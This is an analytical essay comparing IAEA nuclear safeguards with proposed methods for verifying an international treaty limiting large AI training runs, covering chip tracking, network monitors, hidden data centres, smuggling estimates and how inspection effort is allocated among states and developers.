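Chips in different racks must exchange a great deal of data to train a large model together, whereas answers to customers are mostly short pieces of text. A device that limited and recorded the traffic between racks could therefore show that the racks had not worked closely on one job. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, allows for such limits, along with tamper-proof cameras and restrictions on the numerical precision of chips.

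With a limit of one gigabit a second, sending the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model from one rack to another would take about four and a half hours. Ordinary training, which exchanges a similar amount of data at every step, would be impractical. But a developer using DiLoCo would exchange data far less often and could compress it to perhaps a quarter of its size, so each exchange would take about an hour. That is slow but might be tolerable. A limit 100 times lower would rule this out too, but it would also disrupt some ordinary services.

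Network switches can already limit traffic, but the operator controls them. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, for everything that passed through. The operator would keep the data, and an auditor could later demand any part of it and check that it matched the hash. The design uses passive optical splitters to copy the signal, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. The device would not stop a secret training run inside the building, but it should make it infeasible to send the results out unnoticed through the tapped cables. Nobody had built it when the proposal appeared in June 2026, though Cankaya and colleagues thought a small team of engineers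 could make a demonstration version in a few months.

### Logs, fingerprints and keys

A signed workload log would list the jobs each chip had run. If every entry includes a hash of the one before, nobody can later delete or change an entry without causing a mismatch in the hashes. Software for this is common. It shows that the record has not changed since someone signed it, but not that the record was true or complete when it was signed.

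Nuclear inspectors have a partial remedy for this. At some fuel plants, the operator regularly sends operating data to an electronic mailbox, and inspectors visit at random, with little notice. The operator therefore has to commit to its data before knowing whether anyone will check it. An AI developer could similarly deposit a hash of its log every hour.

Inspectors would also want a sensor that did not depend on the log. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current feeding an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and other work, including training hidden within declared inference. The test used real hardware, but it did not reproduce the conditions of a data centre with 100,000 chips and an operator trying to deceive the sensor. A sensor that found a mismatch would have to trigger an automatic copy of the chips' memory, or the evidence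 could vanish as quickly as the gas in an enrichment plant.

Hashes of the weights would serve as fingerprints, linking the log to a particular model. A developer can already hash the weights at intervals during training and deposit the hashes, which take up a few dozen bytes each. A deposited hash would later prove that exactly those weights existed when it was deposited. It would not prove that the developer had trained nothing else. Inspectors also could not use it to recognise a stolen copy that someone had modified, because changing a single weight changes the whole hash. Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips take fingerprints of the weights automatically, which would help inspectors detect undeclared runs, but this is still only a design.

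The signatures on these records depend on secret keys, which a chip can store in a small protected circuit called a hardware security module. The H100 has one, and can sign statements about its identity and the software it started with. But under a treaty, the party that might cheat is the data centre's owner, who can take the machine apart. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract keys from the server processors that work alongside Nvidia's chips, and that an attacker could then fake evidence that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode. Ansari cites a review that found no working prototypes of the on-chip meters and guard processors described earlier.

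If a location check, a workload log and a weight fingerprint all rely on the same key, inspectors should count them as one safeguard. A power meter from a different supplier would add more protection than a fourth check that uses the same key.

### What inspectors can recover after a gap

Suppose that every seal, camera and sensor stops working for a week at a plutonium store and at a data centre. At the store, inspectors can measure the cans again and find out whether 8 kg is missing. At the data centre, they count the chips and find them all there. But the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could have done about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in that week, enough for two runs of 10²⁵. The operator could have moved the resulting weights elsewhere and wiped the machines, leaving no physical trace. Inspectors might still learn something from electricity bills, or from staff, whom Baker and colleagues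 would protect through whistleblower programmes.

Inspectors can put an upper limit on how much computing they missed, because they know how many chips there are. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take this site about 30 days, so the developer could not complete one in a single lost week. But it could save the weights and continue during the next failure. An inspectorate should therefore add up the gaps at all of a developer's sites and treat the lost time as if the developer had spent it on a single run. The draft treaty is stricter and would require operators to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify. That would give operators a strong reason to keep spare cameras, but it would also make every false alarm very expensive.

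Copied weights are a worse problem, because a fast link can carry the file in a few minutes. A gap in monitoring too short to matter for training could therefore be long enough for someone to copy the model. The original file would still be intact, with a matching hash, and no later check could rule out a second copy. The best protection is a permanently slow connection. A site that only trained models might manage with an outgoing link of ten megabits a second, over which a thief could send only about a twentieth of the file in a day. The limit would have to be built into the hardware so that it still worked if the monitor failed.

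## Searching for undeclared activity

Seals, cameras and material balances are useful only at sites a state has declared. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party in good standing to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), had been working on nuclear weapons at undeclared sites.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) from 1972. IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared uranium where the records said it was. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to search the country. Within months, inspectors had uncovered a secret programme with thousands of staff. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq had been installing calutrons, which use large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. Iraq had also done some of the secret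 work at Tuwaitha itself, close to the buildings that inspectors visited.

INFCIRC/153, the model text for the CSA, gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. According to *IAEA Safeguards*, by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, inspectors before 1991 concentrated on what states declared out of habit, not because the law required it. Iraq's programme escaped detection because inspectors' access was limited. On a routine inspection, they could go only to agreed "strategic points" where they could measure or monitor declared material. To go anywhere else, the IAEA had to call a special inspection, which the agreement allows when the state's information is inadequate. But nearly all the IAEA's information came from the state, so it seldom had grounds to call one, and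 it had never used this power to visit an undeclared site.

The IAEA's Safeguards Statement for 1991 admitted that "non-compliance with agreements could occur without detection". In February 1992 the agency's Board of Governors confirmed that inspectors had to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct.

### Wider declarations and short-notice access

The IAEA could take some new measures under existing agreements, such as collecting environmental samples at places inspectors already visited. Others required new legal authority, which states grant by accepting the Additional Protocol (AP) of 1997.

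A state with an AP also declares its uranium mines, its manufacture and export of key equipment such as centrifuge parts, its fuel-cycle research (even if this uses no nuclear material) and its plans for the next ten years. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site. Under this rule, Iraq would have had to explain the other buildings at Tuwaitha. A government that lies has to keep many more statements consistent with one another and with its suppliers' reports.

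The AP also gives inspectors "complementary access", which they can use to check that a site has no undeclared material or to resolve a question about a declaration, but not to check every declaration systematically. The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice for visits away from declared sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The minimum for some visits to declared nuclear facilities is two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. In practice, the shorter notice applies when inspectors are already on the site. The state may ask for managed access to protect its secrets.

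For AI, inspectors could give 24 hours' notice and still find undeclared chips. Ten thousand H100s and their servers weigh about 160 tonnes, and an operator would struggle to remove them unnoticed in a day. But the operator could stop a job and delete its data in minutes, so inspectors might find the chips without learning what they had been used to compute.

### How a swipe sample can reveal past enrichment

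An inspector takes an environmental sample by wiping a small cotton cloth over a surface such as a bench or an air duct, then seals the cloth in a bag and sends it to a laboratory. Enrichment plants process uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and tiny amounts escape when workers connect and disconnect equipment. The gas reacts with moisture in the air to form solid particles, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across. These settle on nearby surfaces and can stay there for years. Each particle has the same enrichment as the gas it came from.

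Laboratory staff locate uranium particles on the cloth and measure them one at a time. In one method, a beam of ions knocks atoms off the particle and a mass spectrometer sorts them by mass. A particle of this size contains several billion uranium atoms, enough for the measurement. Suppose a cloth has picked up 1,000 particles of equal size, 999 with an average enrichment of 3 per cent and one enriched to 60 per cent. If the laboratory dissolved the whole sample and measured the average, it would get 3.06 per cent, which is normal for a plant making reactor fuel. Measuring the particles individually would reveal the highly enriched one.

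A particle does not show where the enrichment took place. When inspectors found highly enriched uranium particles in Iran in 2003, Iran said they had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts. The IAEA later compared the particles with samples from Pakistan, where the parts came from, and the results mostly supported this explanation.

Iran has been less successful in explaining uranium particles that inspectors had found by 2020 at undeclared locations. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) names three such places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and concludes that they were part of a secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The IAEA's Director General said that Iran had tried to sanitise the sites, but inspectors still found evidence of the work more than 15 years after it ended.

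An AI inspectorate would have no equivalent of environmental sampling, which is probably the nuclear method it would miss most. Computation leaves no residue for inspectors to collect, so an inspector who reached a secret data centre a year after a forbidden run might find only an empty building.

### Comparing three streams of information

IAEA analysts use what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other sources, including satellite images, news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the database they use for public material, the Open Source Information System. Software searches the web for keywords about nuclear technology, collects new items twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and ranks them by likely relevance. Each analyst covers a set of countries and spends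 five minutes to an hour a day confirming items, discarding them or correcting their tags.

Comparing sources of information matters more than any single item. A state might declare no enrichment while one of its universities publishes papers on fast-spinning rotors and another government reports selling it special steel. Each fact may have an innocent explanation, but a satellite image of a new building with a large power supply would then give inspectors a reason to ask for access. An image is of limited use without such clues. US satellites had photographed Tarmiya before the war, but analysts did not recognise what it was for.

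Information from outside the IAEA can also be misleading. Some member states have objected that tips from other governments could bias the agency's conclusions, and Hibbs and colleagues recommend that it publish how it checks such tips.

### What the broader conclusion means

An IAEA state evaluation group reviews the three streams for each country and writes a report. The director responsible for that country must approve the findings, a committee of the safeguards department discusses them, and the Director General makes the final decision and reports to the Board. The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion in its report for 1999, about two states where it had found no indication of diversion or of undeclared material or activities.

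Finding no indication is weaker than proving absence. How much weaker depends on how likely the search was to find a secret programme if there was one. Suppose that other governments put the chance of a secret programme at 10 per cent and that the IAEA's search would find half of all such programmes. After the search finds nothing, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5 per cent

If the search would find nine in ten, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. The IAEA uses a detection rate to plan inspections at declared plants, but does not publish one for undeclared activity. Hibbs and colleagues ask it to explain how it measures its performance in finding undeclared activity. They would also like its annual reports to say, as it told the Board in 2002, that all safeguards conclusions are subject to uncertainty.

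Governments tend to leave out this uncertainty. When the United Arab Emirates received the broader conclusion for the fourth year running, its nuclear regulator said the result demonstrated its "continued dedication" to exclusively peaceful activities (Rasheed, 2026, *UAE secures IAEA's highest nuclear safeguards assurance for fourth year*). After drawing the conclusion, the IAEA may also reduce routine inspections of declared material.

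### Which nuclear tools could work for AI

Krawec looked for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA verification tools, for both model development and compute use. Krawec judged each tool's technical feasibility (how complex it would be), institutional feasibility (whether one party could start alone), political feasibility (who would be willing to adopt it) and temporal feasibility (whether it would take a year or decades). The study discusses three tools in detail.

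| IAEA tool | Use in safeguards | AI counterpart | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | Collects public material about nuclear activities | A public database of news, research, patents, leaks and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | States report more than they have to, such as exports of uranium ore concentrate | Developers publish compute summaries, incidents, safety test results and outside audits | Medium |
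| Physical inventory listing | Operators list all nuclear material in a balance area | A confidential list of a data centre's chips, servers, memory, network and cooling equipment | Low |

The database rates highly mainly because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting depends on developers' consent, though many already publish "system cards" describing a new model's capabilities and risks. Krawec suggests that public pressure or the threat of legislation could persuade developers to add more, or that they could form a consortium to agree on standards. Hardware inventories score low because no international body has the power to demand them. Krawec also recommends comparing several streams of information, as the IAEA does, and starting an international research programme on verification, perhaps within the OECD, with American and Chinese participants.

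The study assesses feasibility without testing any of the methods, so it doesn't show how many hidden data centres an open-source database would find. Krawec accepts that coverage would be incomplete. The ratings also reflect today's institutions. A treaty would create the body needed for hardware inventories, and inspectors could learn more from an inventory they could check than from a collection of company announcements. The ranking is therefore more useful for deciding what to build first than what an inspectorate should rely on.

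### How large a data centre could stay hidden

A data centre turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, so a large one needs cooling equipment that is visible from above. *How to Catch a GPU* examines how this evidence weakens as sites get smaller. The last column of the table uses the same H100 training speed as before.

| Size, in H100s | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
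|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Many more of the same | 1 month |

A hall for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are rare on buildings of that size. Joshua Clymer, a researcher, trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore puts the limit of reliable detection at roughly 10,000 H100s, but cautions that this figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit will rise as chips become more efficient, because a 10-megawatt site will do more computing.

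Satellites can observe a state without its permission, but their images are often inconclusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, considers it unlikely that satellites could distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. Infrared images might help show that a data centre is in use, because constant computing and cooling may keep its temperature steady all day.

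Electricity records have a similar weakness, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw nearly the same power day and night, as data centres do. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. One estimate, probably an undercount, puts the number of known data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Inspectors would also have to get the records from the electricity company, and a government hiding its own data centre could tell the company what to hand over.

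All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if someone were, inspectors could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. That is a serious weakness for a treaty that forbids unapproved runs of 10²⁶ operations, because a cluster in this range could finish such a run in one to nine and a half months.

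### Sales records and smuggled chips

Inspectors could also trace where AI chips went. Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, and treats this number as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three days, so this limit does not by itself rule out large undeclared training runs.

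Smuggling makes the sales records less reliable. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's total and more than 100 times the $160 million case described earlier. The estimate's 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

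Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI assumed was about a quarter, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Estimates from the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk are lower but have overlapping ranges. They are weak confirmation because ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the Center's, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the Center's method.

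Most of these chips are probably in ordinary Chinese data centres, and China could declare them if it joined an agreement. But inspectors would not know how many to expect. The top and bottom of Epoch AI's range differ by 1.3 million H100s, about 80 times the 16,000 that could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 180 days. If a declaration left out one cluster of that size, inspectors could not detect the omission by comparing it with this estimate.

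Investigators can also compare countries' trade statistics, which requires no access to facilities. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such a gap can show investigators which route to examine, but it doesn't show where the chips are now.

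Recent prosecutions suggest that visits can fail too. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes an indictment over servers made by the US company Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that inspectors saw non-working dummies after the real servers had gone to China, and that people involved swapped serial-number labels the night before a US government inspection. One defendant pleaded guilty in November 2026, and a company co-founder has pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, inspectors who count boxes and read labels can be fooled, which strengthens the case for making each chip identify itself with a secret key.

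*How to Catch a GPU* points out that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement started. Any hidden stock would also lose value as chips failed and newer ones outperformed them, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People have exposed several secret nuclear sites before inspectors found them. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western intelligence agencies had found the one near Qom before Iran disclosed it in 2009. A hidden data centre would also need builders, electricians, technicians and AI researchers. If 100 people knew about it and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 63 per cent. With 20 people, it would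 be 18 per cent. A government could make a report far less likely by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families, so inspectors could not treat a lack of reports as good evidence that there was no hidden data centre.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to introduce, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. Intelligence agencies can work without the state's consent, but other countries may be unable to check their findings. An accusation from Washington about a Chinese data centre would convince few people in Beijing, and vice versa. The inspectorate could use such a tip as grounds for a visit, as the IAEA does, without accepting it as proof.

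### Is verification practically impossible?

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI would be practically impossible. He reasoned that the most advanced work may be secret and that AI has many users, spreads quickly, often has both civilian and military uses, and can be built into many systems.

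Baker and colleagues had given the strongest published answer a year earlier. They would verify only large-scale use of AI chips, so the number of users and the spread of small systems matter much less. Their six largely independent layers of verification include whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, as well as the chip features, network taps and sensors described earlier. Each layer could verify compliance by itself if states implemented it fully, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also finds workable approaches for some agreements, even on pessimistic assumptions, but accepts that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles.

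That answers most of Kozyulin's points well, but it is weaker on secrecy. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that until engineers have done much more work, a cheat could probably get round the three technical layers. Network taps and power meters also can't detect chips at sites inspectors have never found. To find those chips, inspectors would have to rely on intelligence and people willing to talk, supplemented by satellite images.

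Kozyulin is probably right about a ban on all AI, but too pessimistic about a limit on the largest training runs. An AI inspectorate could at least be more exact than the IAEA about what its searches can find. It could report that it had seen no sign of an undeclared cluster above a certain size, and give the estimated chance that it would have found one if it existed, rather than report only that it had seen no sign of undeclared activity in a country.

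## Deciding how much inspection each party gets

An inspectorate must also decide how to divide its limited number of inspectors among the parties. The IAEA used to give similar plants similar inspections, whichever state they were in. Since 2001 it has gradually introduced a separate inspection plan for each state, based partly on how quickly that state could obtain material for a weapon. Some members object that this invites political bias.

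### Similar plants, similar inspections

From the late 1980s, inspectors followed the Safeguards Criteria, a rulebook that set how often they visited each type of plant and how thoroughly they checked it. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the rulebook was based on the assumption that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. The deadlines for detecting a loss were therefore the same in every country.

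When the same inspection goals apply to every country, the amount of inspection depends mainly on how many plants a country has and what they contain. The timeliness goal for detecting diverted spent fuel is three months, so a country with 50 reactors needs about 200 checks a year and a country with one reactor needs four. Much of the effort therefore went to large, open programmes such as those of Japan, Canada and West Germany, where a secret weapons project would have been hard to hide from the press and parliament, while Iraq received few visits because its declared stock of nuclear material was small.

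The model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements (CSAs), INFCIRC/153, also ties inspection to the amount of material. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, other than a reactor or a sealed store, the limit on routine inspection is

maximum inspector-days a year = 30 × √E

where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms. (The limit never falls below 450 days.) A reprocessing plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium a year could receive up to about 2,700 inspector-days, while the limit for a reactor is 50. Because of the square root, four times as much material only doubles the limit.

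These are ceilings, and the IAEA often needs far fewer days. The agreement has always let it consider some differences between states when setting the actual number. An early IAEA article lists the efficiency of the national accounting system, the state's fuel cycle and its interdependence with other states. But Mayhew (2021), in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, quotes the Russian specialist Valery Bytchkov as saying that the agreement's detailed procedures came from the older plant-by-plant rules, which made it hard to plan for a state as a whole.

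The rulebook was predictable, and nobody had to judge a government to apply it. Its main fault, by the IAEA's own account, was that it listed what inspectors should do without stating what each activity was meant to detect, so inspectors concentrated on completing the list.

### How the IAEA plans for a whole state

Under the state-level concept, the IAEA considers all of a state's nuclear activities and capabilities together and plans its inspections accordingly. The planning has five steps.

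The first is state evaluation, the same comparison of sources that the IAEA uses to decide on the broader conclusion. Most of the information comes from governments, which together send about 700,000 accounting entries a year, and from the IAEA's own inspections. In one cross-check, staff compare a state's declared depleted uranium with a directory of radiotherapy centres, because some radiotherapy machines use the metal as shielding.

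The state evaluation group then carries out acquisition path analysis. It lists the technically plausible routes by which the state could obtain material for a weapon, divides each route into steps, and estimates how long the whole route would take. The analysis does not cover how the state would build the weapon or whether it wants one. An August 2025 IAEA report sorts routes into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term (five years or more). Short routes, and routes that use sensitive material or processes such as enrichment, receive more inspection.

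The inspectors have a technical objective for each step of a route, and they choose one or more measures to meet it from those the state's agreements allow. The table is based on one of the IAEA's examples.

| Step in the route | Technical objective | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Take spent fuel from a declared reactor | Detect missing fuel assemblies | Material accounts, inspections |
| Extract plutonium in a shielded cell at a declared research reactor | Detect reprocessing in the cell | Checks of the design, inspections |
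| Turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site | Detect undeclared conversion | Open sources, short-notice access if the state has an Additional Protocol (AP) |

Inspectors do not need a high chance of detecting every step. If their chances of detecting three steps were 50, 40 and 20 per cent, and these chances were independent, they would detect at least one step 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8). They also prioritise objectives that cover several routes. A state with a uranium conversion plant might instead divert uranium from it, irradiate the uranium secretly in the research reactor, and extract the plutonium. Both routes include reprocessing, so searching for reprocessing helps inspectors detect either one.

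The last step is an annual plan that lists the year's inspections and the work at headquarters. One visit can serve several objectives. Afterwards, staff check whether they carried out the planned work and whether it met each objective, and they may add visits if it did not.

By the end of 2019, the IAEA had state-level plans for 132 of the 183 states where it applied safeguards, according to Bytchkov and Cooley's *IAEA Safeguards System*. The change was smaller than this total suggests, because at least 52 of those states had small quantities protocols and therefore little or no nuclear material. Only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had a plan. The IAEA has since revised its method, and by mid-2025 it had used the new version to write or update plans for 45 states, all with the broader conclusion.

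### The six state-specific factors

The IAEA adjusts each plan using six state-specific factors, and says the list is exhaustive.

| Factor | Example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Type of agreement and latest conclusion | The state has an AP and the broader conclusion | Objectives and available measures |
| Fuel cycle and technical capabilities | The state can build centrifuges | Routes and their priority |
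| Technical capabilities of the national accounting authority | The authority has its own measuring equipment | Scope for joint inspections |
| Whether certain measures are practical | The state permits remote cameras | Choice and frequency of measures |
| Cooperation between the state and the IAEA | Reports arrive on time | Amount of checking |
| The IAEA's experience in the state | Power cuts often stop the cameras | Choice and frequency of measures |

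Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, stress that the factors are not a way of grading states. Poor cooperation, for instance, does not create a new route to a bomb, so it should not change the objectives or their priority, though inspectors may need more visits to meet them. The cause of poor cooperation also matters, since an authority that lacks trained staff needs help, while one that refuses access may have to answer to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

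### Has the effort moved?

The IAEA published figures in 2014 that compare its spending with the amount of nuclear material in different groups of states.

| Group | States | Share of safeguarded material | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans based on the broader conclusion | 53 | 75% | About 50% |
| CSA and AP, no broader conclusion | 54 | About 2% | About 8% |
| CSA only | 55 | 2% | More than 20% |

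Per unit of material, the IAEA spent at least 15 times as much on states with only a CSA as on the 53 states with plans. This is weaker evidence of a shift than it looks, because large programmes hold a great deal of spent fuel, which is cheap to inspect with seals and cameras, while inspecting even a little material in a country has some fixed costs. The CSA-only group also included Iran, which probably accounted for a large part of the group's 20 per cent.

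Robertson (2016), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Approach to Allocation of Safeguards Resources*, tested the question more carefully with a multivariable linear regression on the IAEA's data for 2013 and 2014. The scale of a state's safeguarded nuclear industry explained much of the variation in both cost and inspection days, and the relationship was nearly linear. Robertson found this surprising because a country with twice as many reactors does not have twice as many routes to a bomb. The results suggested that the IAEA was still allocating its effort in much the same way as under the old rules.

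The data are old, and they come from a time when even the 53 existing plans relied mainly on the rulebook for declared plants. But the IAEA reported in 2025 that its revised plans had barely changed the total number of visits and other field activities. Nearly all the states concerned could expect the same number or fewer, and a few needed slightly more. The focus within each country changed more than the totals did, so scale probably still explains much of the difference between countries.

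### The argument about bias

The concept became controversial in 2012, when some member states complained about both the idea and the IAEA's explanation of it. Russia objected most strongly. The number of visits used to depend on what a plant contained, which anyone could check, but now it also depends on what IAEA officials think a government is capable of and how well it cooperates in their view. A hostile government could also pass on tips to have a rival inspected more heavily. *The Future of IAEA Safeguards*, from the US non-profit NTI, quotes the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, as saying in 2019 that safeguards must remain "unbiased and depoliticised".

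The IAEA held six technical meetings with member states in 2014 before publishing its detailed reply. It said that the six factors are based on facts and exclude political considerations, and that its staff assess them objectively. Every state with the same type of agreement goes through the same process, and the plans give inspectors no new rights. Tips from other governments are a very small part of the information, and the IAEA admitted that some had turned out not to be credible. The list of 53 states with plans gives some support to the IAEA's answer, since it included Cuba, Libya and Uzbekistan as well as Canada, Germany and Japan.

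The reply is convincing about the facts but less so about how much inspection they justify. Anyone can check whether a report arrived late, but it takes judgement to decide how many extra visits that justifies. Cooley and Moran considered scoring the factors numerically and concluded that most could not be meaningfully quantified, although inspectors could measure some parts of them.

Estimates of how long a route would take can be unreliable even without political bias. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed proposed methods and historical evidence for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and found that such estimates can be very uncertain and prone to bias, which could make safeguards less effective and less efficient. Intelligence agencies have made large errors in such estimates. In 1948 the CIA thought the first Soviet nuclear test would most likely take place in mid-1953,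 but it took place in August 1949. Kim and colleagues also discuss using algorithms instead of human judgement, but call this contentious and say it needs testing.

The IAEA has since replaced some of its staff's judgement with standard values. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, and from the European Commission helped it define a model secret plant, with a standard time for processing one significant quantity of material. Two groups of analysts are now less likely to reach different answers for similar countries. But the standard times could still be wrong, and the plans for every country would then share the error. The categories also make small differences matter, because a route estimated at 23 months counts as near term and one at 25 months does not.

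Outsiders cannot easily check the results. Bytchkov and Cooley point out that the IAEA keeps the full plans confidential, even from the state concerned, and that nobody outside the agency had assessed whether they worked. Some secrecy is justified, because a state that could read its own plan would know which routes inspectors watched least. Bytchkov and Cooley recommend more reporting on methods and performance. The European Union supports the state-level concept but, according to the EEAS, was still looking forward to more information about it in June 2026.

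### Sharing 1,000 inspector-days among four AI developers

Suppose an AI inspectorate has 1,000 inspector-days a year to inspect four licensed developers that together own a million H100 chips. The rules forbid unapproved training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

- Alder is a cloud company with 500,000 chips. It works in an open country that tracks every chip from the factory.
- Birch is a state laboratory with 300,000 chips, in a country that makes its own.
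- Cedar is a company with 150,000 chips, all bought from abroad through tracked sales.
- Elm has 50,000 chips. Its government employs skilled hackers, and a sister company rents out chips in a country outside the agreement.

If the inspectorate divides the inspection days by chip count, Alder gets 500, Birch 300, Cedar 150 and Elm 50. For path analysis, it needs to estimate how many months each developer would take to obtain a forbidden model by each of four routes.

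| Route | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a declared cluster | 2 | 3 | Just over 6 | 19 |
| Hidden cluster | 24 | 5 | 24 | 12 |
| Stolen weights | 24 | 9 | 24 | 4 |
| Rented foreign compute | 12 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

The figures for misuse assume that a developer could divert a tenth of its declared chips, each working at the training speed used earlier. Other figures involve more guesswork. The five-month estimate for Birch to use a hidden cluster includes three months to install 50,000 chips and two for the training run. Elm could complete a run in five months on 20,000 of its sister company's chips. The estimates for stolen weights depend on how good each country's hackers are, which inspectors would find very hard to measure.

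Suppose the inspectorate gives five points to a route that takes less than six months, two to one that takes six to 18 months, and one to anything longer. Alder then has 9 points, Birch 13, Cedar 5 and Elm 13, for a total of 40, and each point is worth 25 days. The next table compares the result with the chip count and with a square-root rule like the one in INFCIRC/153.

| Method | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Elm |
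|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 500 | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| Square root of chip count, rounded | 380 | 290 | 210 | 120 |
| Path analysis | 225 | 325 | 125 | 325 |

Path analysis moves 275 inspection days from Alder to Elm. Elm then receives about 14 times as much inspection as Alder for each chip it owns. Birch gains 25 days and Cedar loses 25. If the purpose is to stop a forbidden run, this is probably a better use of inspectors than allocating days by chip count, which gives Alder half the days and leaves the foreign chips that Elm could use almost uninspected.

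But many of Elm's 325 days would be hard to use. Inspectors have no right to enter the sister company's data centre, because its host country has not joined the agreement. They would have to study satellite images, trade records and payments instead, or persuade the host to admit them. To guard against stolen weights, they might do better to check security at Alder, which has models worth stealing. The inspectorate should therefore treat the days as work on a route, wherever inspectors do it, and not as visits to the developer.

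### Why rivals would dispute the ranking

Elm's government would ask who supplied the evidence about its hackers. If Alder's government did, Elm would have good reason to suspect that a competitor was using the inspectorate against it. Birch would dispute the five-month estimate for a hidden cluster, but it might have to reveal how many chips its factories make to prove its case. Birch and Elm could point out that Alder owns half the chips and could finish a forbidden run in two months, faster than anyone else, yet its inspections would fall by more than half.

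Small changes in the estimates would also shift inspection days between parties. If analysts put Birch's hidden cluster at seven months instead of five, that route would fall from five points to two, and Birch's share would drop from 325 days to about 270. The other three would get more inspection although nothing about them had changed. Birch would have a strong reason to argue over those two months, and the inspectorate could not show that its figure was right.

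The IAEA has largely avoided this kind of quarrel among the great powers. It carries out acquisition path analysis only for states with CSAs, which excludes the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, so Russia was objecting to a method that would apply mainly to other countries. An AI inspectorate would have to rank the United States and China, and each would want the other to be inspected more.

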